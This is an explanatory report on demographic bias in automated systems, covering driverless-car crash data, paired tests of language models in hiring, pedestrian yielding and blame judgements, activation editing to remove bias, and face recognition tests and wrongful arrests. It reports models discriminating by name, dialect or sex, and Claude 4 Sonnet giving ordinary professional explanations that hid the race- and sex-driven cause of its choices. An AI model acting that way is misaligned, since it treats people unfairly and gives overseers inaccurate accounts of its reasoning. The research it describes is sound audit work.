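| | Crashes injuring children | Crashes injuring adults | Reduction for children | Reduction for adults | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, expected | 10 | 83 | | | |
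| Waymo, first possibility | 1 | 6 | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Waymo, second possibility | 4 | 3 | 60% | 96% | 93% |

The overall figure is the same in both cases. In principle, a group that accounted for fewer than seven of the expected crashes could be worse off than with human drivers, just as early airbags left young children worse off. There is no evidence that this has happened with Waymo, but its published results cannot rule it out. Nor can they show whether a working taxi has the same difficulty detecting children that research detectors have.

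For the smallest groups, recording more about each victim would not be enough to show whether automated cars are safer. If human drivers would injure one wheelchair user on average over the same distance, they would still have a 37% chance of injuring none, so a record of no injuries would be weak evidence. National statistics break down pedestrian deaths by race, but Waymo has not driven far enough for a comparison of fatal crashes.

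Researchers would also need to know how often members of each group encounter the cars. To avoid counting everyone on the street, they could compare each group's share of the people injured by driverless cars with its share of those injured by human drivers on the same roads, as in the comparison of cyclists and pedestrians. Both sets of records would need to describe the victims in the same way.

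Companies could get an answer without waiting for injuries. Their cars' sensors record the people the cars pass, including the many they avoid safely. An auditor with access to those recordings could measure how far away the car was when it first detected children, adults and wheelchair users, and how much time it had left to stop for each.

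## Language models given the same case with a different person

Crash reports contain little information about the victims, but in a paired test, researchers choose the person's characteristics. They write a case, such as a job application or a pedestrian about to cross a road, make a second version that differs only in the person described, and compare a program's decisions on the two. Most recent paired tests examine large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce written answers. Employers use these models to screen applicants, and some engineers want them to supply "common sense" for automated cars.

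### How a paired test works

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to screen pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real American job adverts. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models assessed each candidate separately, answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

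Only pairs with different answers affect the result. Out of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, accepted only the white candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap in favour of white candidates was therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points.

The name changed the answer in 5.8% of pairs, but most of the changes cancelled out, so a small gap between groups can hide many arbitrary decisions about individuals. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, changed its answer in 15.2% of pairs, but the gap was only 3.0 points, in favour of Black candidates.

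Giving a language model two versions of a text that differ only in a name isolates cause better than any crossing experiment or crash comparison. Two volunteers at a kerb, for example, always differ in more than race. But Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) that a name also gives clues about education, income and citizenship.

The design detects disparate treatment but not disparate impact. If a model rejects everyone without a degree, it will reject both versions of a candidate who lacks one, and the test will show no gap even if far more members of one group lack degrees. The cases are also artificial, and a model may behave differently when it processes a real application or a real street.

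### Whether the car should stop

Irem Yoldas and colleagues at King's College London, including Brandão, built a paired test for driving called FairYield, which they describe in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. They began with 3,346 photographs taken from cars, each showing one pedestrian about to cross. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, described each scene in up to five sentences. The researchers deleted any mention of the pedestrian's sex and discarded descriptions that implied the car had to stop, leaving 3,157 scenes. They then inserted a trait, such as "blind", "Muslim" or "wealthy", into the descriptions, and four language models decided whether the car should stop.

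Qwen-3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, varied most. It chose to stop 92% of the time when the text did not mention the pedestrian's sex, but 61% of the time when the pedestrian was a woman. For a "paralysed" pedestrian it stopped 10% of the time. It also stopped less often for people described as "nonspeaking" or as having ADHD than for people described as "able-bodied" or "normal".

The other three models stopped nearly every time. Llama-3.1 stopped in at least 99.6% of scenes for every disability label except "paralysed", for which it stopped in 95%. Mistral stopped for 98% of women and 97% of men, and less often when the text didn't state the pedestrian's sex. GPT-4o's stopping rates differed between groups by about half a percentage point. It stopped slightly less often for Muslim, Christian and Sikh pedestrians than for Jewish ones, a difference that is statistically significant only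 because the test was so large.

The 61% and 92% figures compare women with pedestrians of unstated sex, not with men. Qwen-3's rate for men fell between the two. The result for "paralysed" may come partly from the wording, since a model could infer that a paralysed person cannot be walking into the road and conclude that the car need not stop. That would be a failure of reasoning rather than prejudice, but a car that followed the advice would still drive at someone about to cross.

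This result also does not look like a bias copied from drivers, because the few field studies of disabled pedestrians found no clear sign that drivers yield to them less.

### A weaker test with photographs

Editing a photograph so that only the pedestrian's race or sex changes is much harder than editing a sentence, so the researchers used a different method for vision-language models. They started with 23,812 photographs and asked each model whether the pedestrian meant to cross and whether the car had to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked it whether the car should stop and, separately, asked it to guess the pedestrian's sex, skin tone, religion and other traits. They then compared the model's decisions across the groups it had guessed.

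| Model | Median stop rate across groups | A difference between guessed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL | 30% | 35% for women, 28% for men |
| SPHINX | 15% | 20% for Black pedestrians, 10% for white |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 8% | 7% for the fairest skin, 0% for dark skin |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1% | 50% for Indian pedestrians, below 4% for most others |

Qwen-2.5-VL's result matches the racial gap that some field experiments found among American drivers, while SPHINX's result is the opposite. Neither result shows that race caused the decision, because the photographs also differ in traffic, distance, light and clothing. A model may use the same background details to guess a pedestrian's ethnicity and to decide whether to stop.

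The low overall rates of stopping are a bigger danger than any gap between groups in the table. These models usually chose not to stop the car just after answering that it needed to stop, which would make them unfit to drive even if they treated every group identically.

GPT-4o refused to guess people's traits, so the researchers could not include it in this test. A safeguard that keeps a model from profiling strangers can also keep researchers from testing it for discrimination.

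FairYield is a warning about using general-purpose models in cars, but it did not test any car on the road. Apart from GPT-4o, the models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), partly because larger ones are hard to run on a car's own computer. None of the models is current. They were not driving but answering questions, each about a single moment, without a real car's sensors, maps and emergency braking.

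### Résumé tests that disagree

There are far more paired tests of hiring than of driving, and their results conflict even on which group the models favour. Researchers at the University of Washington (2024) put names associated with Black and white men and women on more than 550 real résumés, and three models favoured the white-associated names 85% of the time. These were embedding models, which convert a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measure how closely they match.

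Tests of models that write answers have more often found a preference for women. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which researchers gave five models about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that Rozado tested 22 models across 70 professions and found that nearly all preferred women. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men.

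Gao and colleagues found that the direction differed between an older model and newer ones. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 points, favouring white candidates | 1.9 points, favouring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | 5.8 points, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point, favouring Black candidates | 2.1 points, favouring women |
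| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.4 points, favouring Black candidates | not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | not significant | not significant |

None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white candidates. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to make models behave well first reversed the old bias and then, in some models, removed it. That explanation is plausible but hard to test with a single model from 2023. The results do establish that a language model need not have a racial gap of this kind. GPT-5.4-mini showed none in 24,024 pairs, although the same company's earlier model did.

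A preference for Black or female applicants is still disparate treatment. A white man whom DeepSeek-V3.1 rejects because of his name has the same complaint as a Black woman whom GPT-3.5 rejects because of hers.

Keita and colleagues asked a different question and found an advantage for men. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. For each version, five models estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, salary estimates were higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the difference was $899 a year.

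Only part of that gap comes from the candidate's stated sex. The male and female versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers separated the two effects on 300 résumés by mixing the wording and the names. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest. In the senior expert role, the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable in only one of the four models tested. The models in this study are old and include GPT-3.5.

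Some careful tests have found no statistically significant bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage. They published their analysis plan in advance and changed only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Whether the model rated applicants one at a time or ranked them together mattered about as much as who the applicants were.

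An audit that finds no gap between groups is informative only if it could have detected one. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) argues that few résumé audits check this. A simple check would be to instruct a model to favour one group and see whether the audit detects the bias.

These conflicting findings could all be correct. A model can prefer women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them, just as a human employer can. An employer therefore learns little from a general claim that language models favour women or men, and needs a test of the particular model, instructions and type of decision involved.

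### How realistic details bring a gap back

Developers also run paired tests. In October 2024, OpenAI released a study of how users' names affect ChatGPT's answers. A year earlier, researchers at Anthropic tested a model on 70 scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, and found that simply instructing it not to consider race, sex or age largely removed the differences in its decisions.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructing models to avoid bias does not work reliably. They asked models to screen real IT résumés with altered names, and always included such an instruction. In the simple version of the task, the gaps were close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

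Adding details from Meta's page widened Mistral Small's gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the page's phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds made little difference.

Asking the three commercial models to reason step by step before answering removed the gap. The gap returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They used an older Claude model for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. An employer who tested one set of instructions and found no gap could therefore reintroduce one by changing a sentence that has nothing to do with race.

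The model's explanations would not reveal the problem. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet invited Black and female candidates to interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The researchers examined its explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. Every explanation gave an ordinary professional reason, and none mentioned race or sex. The researchers could identify the cause only by comparing the two versions of each résumé, and a real applicant sends only one.

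A model can also pass a direct test for bias and still make stereotyped associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a test in which a model assigns each word to one of two groups. The score is the sum of the two shares of words that match the stereotype, minus 1. If a model links 80% of family words to women and 70% of career words to men, its score is 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, while an even split gives 0. Step-by-step reasoning lowered scores for some stereotypes but not all. But a lower score is weak evidence about decisions, since a model may associate women with family and still shortlist them fairly.

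### Dialect as a clue to race

Writing style can act as a proxy for race even when the text contains no name. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in Standard American English and asked about the writer. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for users of African American English and more often favoured convicting them of crimes.

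The researchers also found that training with human feedback, in which a model learns to produce the answers people rate highly, did not remove this prejudice. It could widen the gap between a model's open statements about Black people and its treatment of someone who writes in their dialect. Raters can easily mark down an insult, but a slightly worse job suggestion looks harmless unless they see it beside the one given to someone who writes in standard English.

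African American English differs from standard American English in both prestige and association with race, so comparing the two cannot show which difference affects a model's treatment of the writer. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji at Dalhousie University in Canada tried to separate the two by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which both suggest a Black writer but differ in prestige. If only race mattered, a model should treat the two Nigerian varieties alike. If only prestige mattered, Nigerian Standard English should do about as well as standard American English.

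Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties. Ten models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The researchers measured how strongly each model linked the writer to words such as "reliable" or "shady", and found from more than 500,000 judgements that models can attach different stereotypes to different varieties. The test measured associations with adjectives, so it does not establish how many tenants a landlord's software would turn away.

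Orji argues that because the sentences mean the same thing, any difference must come from the dialect. That is right, but it doesn't explain why the dialect makes a difference. A model may have learned a stereotype about the speakers, or it may handle the dialect less well because its training data contained less of it. The effect on the applicant is the same in both cases, but more training text in Nigerian Pidgin might fix the second problem and not the first.

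### Blame for men and women

Several 2026 studies tested whether models judge the same bad behaviour differently in men and women. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 conflicts in which the narrator has behaved badly and asks for an opinion. Each conflict has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Another language model scored each answer, including whether it put full blame on the narrator. The table shows how often four of the ten models tested put full blame on the narrator.

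| Model | Men, couples | Women, couples | Men, public disputes | Women, public disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |

Across all ten models, men received full blame more often than women, by 23 points in conflicts between couples and by 6 points in public disputes. Answers to men also contained more condemnation and less empathy. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models had wider gaps, and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably narrow them.

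Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers but was also one of the models tested, and it could have been harsher on men. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because GPT-5.4 agreed with Gemini on the direction of the gap in 97.5% of comparisons, and human readers who did not know the narrator's sex agreed with Gemini's judgement on about 80% of the answers they compared.

The larger gap, among couples, is harder to interpret. As Popular AI points out in *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (2026), both people's sexes changed between versions, because male narrators had female partners and female narrators had male ones. The models may have judged bad behavior more harshly when men did it, or when women suffered from it. In the public disputes, only the narrator's sex changed, so the 6-point gap there is the better estimate of how much it matters.

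Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, separated the effect of the writer's sex from that of the other person's sex. They took 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and rewrote each in four versions to cover every combination of the two people's sexes. Female writers had 9% to 52% lower odds of being blamed than male writers, depending on the model. The other person's sex had a larger effect, with the writer's odds of blame 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when that person was female.

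Those factors make the effect on verdicts sound larger than it was. Changing one person's sex altered 5% to 19% of verdicts, and some of the changes favoured men. The net shift towards women was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

Newer models differ sharply from one another. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, varying whether the victim was a woman or a man. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), GPT-5.5 averaged 1.0 for abusing a woman and 6.1 for abusing a man. Claude Fable 5 averaged 4.8 and 5.1, but it refused to answer 16 of the 50 times it was asked about abusing a woman and never refused when asked about abusing a man.

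Three models treated both sexes identically. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 every time, and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 every time, so equal treatment does not show whether the underlying judgement was good. Each average comes from 50 repetitions of a single question, which measures how consistently a model answers that question but not whether it would respond the same way to another dilemma.

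Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which people were also more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, and suggest that the models may amplify an intuition present in their training text. They tested models released up to June 2026, the most recent in any of these studies, but developers have since released newer ones.

### Deleting identity from the text

If a trait should not affect a decision, the simplest remedy is to remove it before the model sees the case. FairYield offers some support for this, because on average its models chose to stop more often when they had no information about the pedestrian's identity. Mistral was an exception, choosing to stop less often when the pedestrian's sex was left out. In a car where one model describes the scene and another decides what to do, a filter between the two could delete such details. The filter would have details to delete, because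 the model that wrote FairYield's descriptions mentioned the pedestrian's sex 258 times without being prompted to.

A filter for words such as "woman" or "Black" will miss subtler clues to a person's identity. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a test in which nine models could still infer demographic identity from the prose of anonymized résumés. Removing the clues in someone's dialect would mean rewriting everything they wrote.

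Removing names from only some applications creates a new inequality. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that some models scored named candidates of every race lower, while others scored them higher. An employer would need to remove names from all applications, not only when an applicant asks.

Some traits should affect how a car responds to a pedestrian. A blind person may not see the car, and someone with a walking frame needs longer to cross. A filter that deleted every mention of disability would prevent the car from giving these people more time. The filter could instead pass on facts that matter for safety, such as how fast the person is moving, and withhold religion, ethnicity and wealth. In a paired test, stopping less often for blind people should therefore count as a fault, but stopping more often should not.

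### Editing the model itself

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the effect of race and sex inside the model. As a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer of the network. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers. The edit has four steps:

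1. Run the model on texts that differ only in the person's race, and average the activations for each group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other. After rescaling, the result is a direction, u, that separates the groups.
3. Measure where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the model processes a real résumé, move its activations along u until they reach b.

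If v is the original list of numbers, the edited list is

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u,

where v · u is the position of v along the direction. Suppose the average is 1 for texts about white candidates and 3 for texts about Black candidates, so that b is 2. A résumé at 2.7 moves to 2, and so does one at 1.2. The later layers can then no longer use that direction to distinguish the candidates, while everything else in the activations stays the same. The researchers repeat the procedure for sex.

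The researchers tested the edit on four open models, whose internal numbers anyone can change. It cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every setting and usually to under 1 point. It also reduced the preference linked to colleges, although the researchers had found the directions using unrelated texts that signalled race in other ways. This suggests that the models represented race similarly whether the clue was a name or a college.

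Reducing the bias lowered Mistral Small's score on a standard test of general knowledge by only 0.1 points, but it lowered the smaller Gemma-3 model's score by 3.7. An earlier attempt by other researchers removed only about half the bias and worked poorly when the wording of the task changed, so success with these four models does not guarantee success with others.

The edit requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial system over the internet does not have, so the developer would have to apply it. It also works only for traits somebody has thought to look for. Karvonen and Marks covered two races and two sexes, but not age, disability or dialect, and they did not test the edit on decisions about whether a car should stop.

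## Face recognition tests and wrongful arrests

Government laboratories have tested face recognition on millions of photographs of people whose sex, age, and race or country of birth were known. Pedestrian detectors have had no comparable test, and their skin-tone results depend on a few thousand labelled people. Police have also arrested innocent people whom face recognition software picked out, so some victims of its errors are known by name.

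### Detecting, verifying and searching

"Face recognition" often covers several tasks that can go wrong in different ways.

| Task | Question | Example | Possible result of a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there a face in this picture? | A camera choosing where to focus | A blurred photograph |
| Verification | Do these two pictures show the same person? | Unlocking a phone | A stranger gets in |
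| Identification | Is anyone in this database similar enough? | Spotting banned gamblers in a casino | Staff eject the wrong person |
| Investigation | Who in this database is most similar? | Searching police custody photographs | An innocent person becomes a suspect |

The software compares two faces by turning each photograph into a long list of numbers and calculating how similar the lists are. It reports a match if the similarity score reaches a threshold. As with a pedestrian detector, a lower threshold means fewer misses but more false matches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest tests of this software. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, warns that scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the pictures show the same person.

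Police have often run searches without a threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of faces, such as the 50 most similar, even when the person in the picture is not in the database. In that case every candidate is wrong, and a human has to reject them all.

A large database turns a tiny error rate into a substantial one. If f is the chance that photographs of two different people match, and the software compares a face with N others, the chance of at least one false match is

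1 − (1 − f)^N,

which is close to N × f when that product is small. NIST gives an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which f is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. A search for a woman who is not in the database has an 18% chance of a false match, against 0.8% for a man. Women are a fifth of the database, but if police searched for equal numbers of women and men, about 96% of the false matches would be women. (Some programs do not compare faces one by one, so their false matches may grow more slowly with the database.)

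### Gender Shades and its retest

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study that did most to start the public debate, tested whether commercial programs could tell a person's sex from a photograph, which is not one of these four tasks. Existing test collections were mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in another), so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. The table gives the share of each group whose sex the programs got wrong.

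| Company | Lighter-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned women, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

The retest added two companies. Amazon's program misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 23%. The contrast with the first three companies suggests that public measurement pushed those three to improve, since general progress in the field should have helped all five. With only five companies, though, other differences between them could explain the contrast.

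*Gender Shades* tested how well programs classify gender from photographs of faces. People have often cited it as evidence about face recognition, which it did not test. A program that mistakes a woman for a man may still match two photographs of her correctly.

### NIST's 2019 study

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) evaluated 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Each algorithm used one match threshold for everyone, as most working systems do.

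False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and old people. Some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, so the pattern depends at least partly on how developers train the software.

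Misses followed a different pattern. In mugshots, Black people had the lowest miss rates of any racial group, but in the lower-quality border photographs, misses were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that bad photography can cause such gaps, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or is at the wrong height for a very tall or short person. Better cameras and lighting can reduce misses, but they do much less to reduce false matches, whose rates vary between groups even in excellent portraits.

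Most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups, but a few highly accurate search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC, had no detectable difference in false positives. Overall miss rates ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%, and algorithms with very low miss rates have little room for a gap in misses between groups.

### The most recent American results

NIST's current search test uses a database of about 350,000 people from four regions. For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that 1 in 500 searches for an Eastern European woman who is not in the database returns a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

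Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women and so offers more chances for a false match. Adjusting for that reduces the gap to about 60-fold. A different database could therefore shrink or widen the gap even with the same software.

According to NIST, the leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more errors for some groups than for others, although some developers have addressed the problem since 2019. NIST has given developers results by group since 2017. The testing may not have caused the improvement, because the software was getting better anyway. But greater overall accuracy did not remove the gaps by itself. In 2019, Grother and colleagues noted that developers entered the tests mainly to reduce missed matches across all people, a goal that gives them little reason to equalize false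 matches between groups.

In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) says that a search with a leading algorithm will find the right person if that person is in the database and the photographs are good and not too old. Children remain difficult to identify because their faces change quickly. An algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who were first photographed as young teenagers and then searched for using photographs taken ten years later. Very low-resolution pictures can also produce false matches, which matters when police search with an image from a distant security camera.

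### The software behind the UK's Police National Database

British police search custody photographs in the Police National Database with software from the company Cognitec. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reports a test of the version police were using. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, many of them actors and extras, in custody-style portraits, selfies and ordinary snapshots. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers from six groups. The volunteer had a reference photograph in the database in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914.

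With no threshold, the software put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The differences appeared when the laboratory applied a threshold and searched for people who were not in the database. The table shows how often those searches returned a false match.

| Group | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
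| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Right person found, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The same software could look fair or grossly unfair depending on one setting. At a setting of 0.9, nobody had a false match. At 0.8, the false match rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The figure for white people appears to come from a single false match, so its ratio to the other figures is very uncertain, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Race alone also describes the pattern poorly, since Black men had far fewer false matches at 0.8 than Black women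 or Asian men.

The rate at which the software missed people also differed by group. At a threshold of 0.9, it found 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers. A high threshold therefore protects innocent people in every group but makes the software less likely to identify a Black offender than an Asian one, which disadvantages the victims of Black offenders.

The laboratory also examined who would appear first on the candidate list if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. Black women make up about 1% of those arrests. In searches for people not in the database, they would be 4% of the top candidates without a threshold and 9% with a threshold of 0.7, while white men's share would fall from 47% to 29%. But the threshold would leave 87% of these lists empty, so out of 1,000 searches, the number that wrongly put a Black woman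 first would fall from about 40 to 12, and the number for white men from about 470 to 38. The threshold would therefore reduce these errors for every group but increase the relative disparity between groups.

*Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), an earlier test by the laboratory, reached a similar conclusion about NEC software used with live cameras by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At a threshold of 0.6, differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant, but at lower thresholds the software falsely matched Black people more often.

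### How the police and the Home Office responded

The Home Office, which commissioned the Cognitec test, published the results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it sooner.

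Some police forces had known for longer. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and had successfully lobbied to keep using the biased one. Their complaint had some basis, because raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 in the laboratory's test lost about 7 of every 100 correct matches, and the loss would probably be greater with poor photographs. But the additional suspects at a lower threshold include innocent people, who in the test were disproportionately Black women and Asian people.

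The police also had an old version of the software. It was version 5.5, released in 2020, although the company had reached version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. That does not rule out bias. At 0.85, the old software's gaps in false matches were not statistically significant either, even though its rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people. A test with a few hundred volunteers can easily fail to confirm a gap of that size.

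In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced legislation and an independent watchdog. A week later, the police inspectorate reported on searches of stored photographs. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, says inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found problems that a better algorithm would not correct. Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead to check, not evidence, and others uploaded blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces.

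Live facial recognition can produce very few false matches when the match threshold is strict and the list of wanted people is short. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that railway police scanned more than 500,000 faces and had one false match, but made no arrests as a direct result of the system. A single false match is too few to compare error rates between demographic groups.

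### From a match to an arrest

The laboratory's figures show that an officer's experience with the software can be misleading. Suppose police search for 1,000 white women and 1,000 Black women, and half of each group are in the database. The table gives the share of the resulting leads that would point to the wrong person.

| Threshold | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0% | 1% |
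| 0.8 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 3% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 42% |

At 0.8, an officer who had mostly searched for white suspects would have learned that a match is almost always right. But about one in 11 of the Black women the software returned would be the wrong person. The real database has more than 19 million photographs, about 100 times as many as the one in the test, so it also contains many more strangers who look alike.

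Human review is supposed to catch these mistakes, but people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. Grother cites a 2015 experiment by David White and colleagues that used software for screening passport applications. Participants who looked for an adult in a list of similar faces made errors more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, although specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better.

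Grother's examples of wrongful arrests include Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A search of about 49 million photographs had matched a poor image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence. Police then showed his picture, among others, to a security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody. Grother also cites Nijeer Parks, who spent ten days in jail in New Jersey in 2019 for a crime committed about 30 miles from where he was at the time.

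The contractor's choice did not independently confirm the match, because the software had searched photographs of millions of people for someone who resembled the thief, and anyone comparing the result with the video was likely to see a resemblance. Detroit police repeated the mistake in 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after the victim picked her photograph from a photo line-up built around a software match. She was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the department agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

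By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match, and more have been reported since. Most of the people arrested were Black. The count cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many searches American police have run. It also leaves out anyone who pleaded guilty, or whose case collapsed before a lawyer discovered that police had used the software. It cannot show how much of the racial pattern comes from the algorithm either, because police may search for Black suspects more often and may check a match less carefully when the suspect is Black.

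### Choosing a threshold for the worst-served group

NIST advises operators to set the threshold by the group with the most false positives. On the British figures, an operator who allowed an average false positive rate of up to 3% could choose a threshold of 0.8, where the rate for Black women is 9.9%. Applying the 3% limit to every group would rule out 0.8 but permit 0.85. The software would then find 97.4% of the people in the database instead of 99.0%. A separate threshold for each group could avoid some of that loss, but a search system usually has no information about who is in the photograph.

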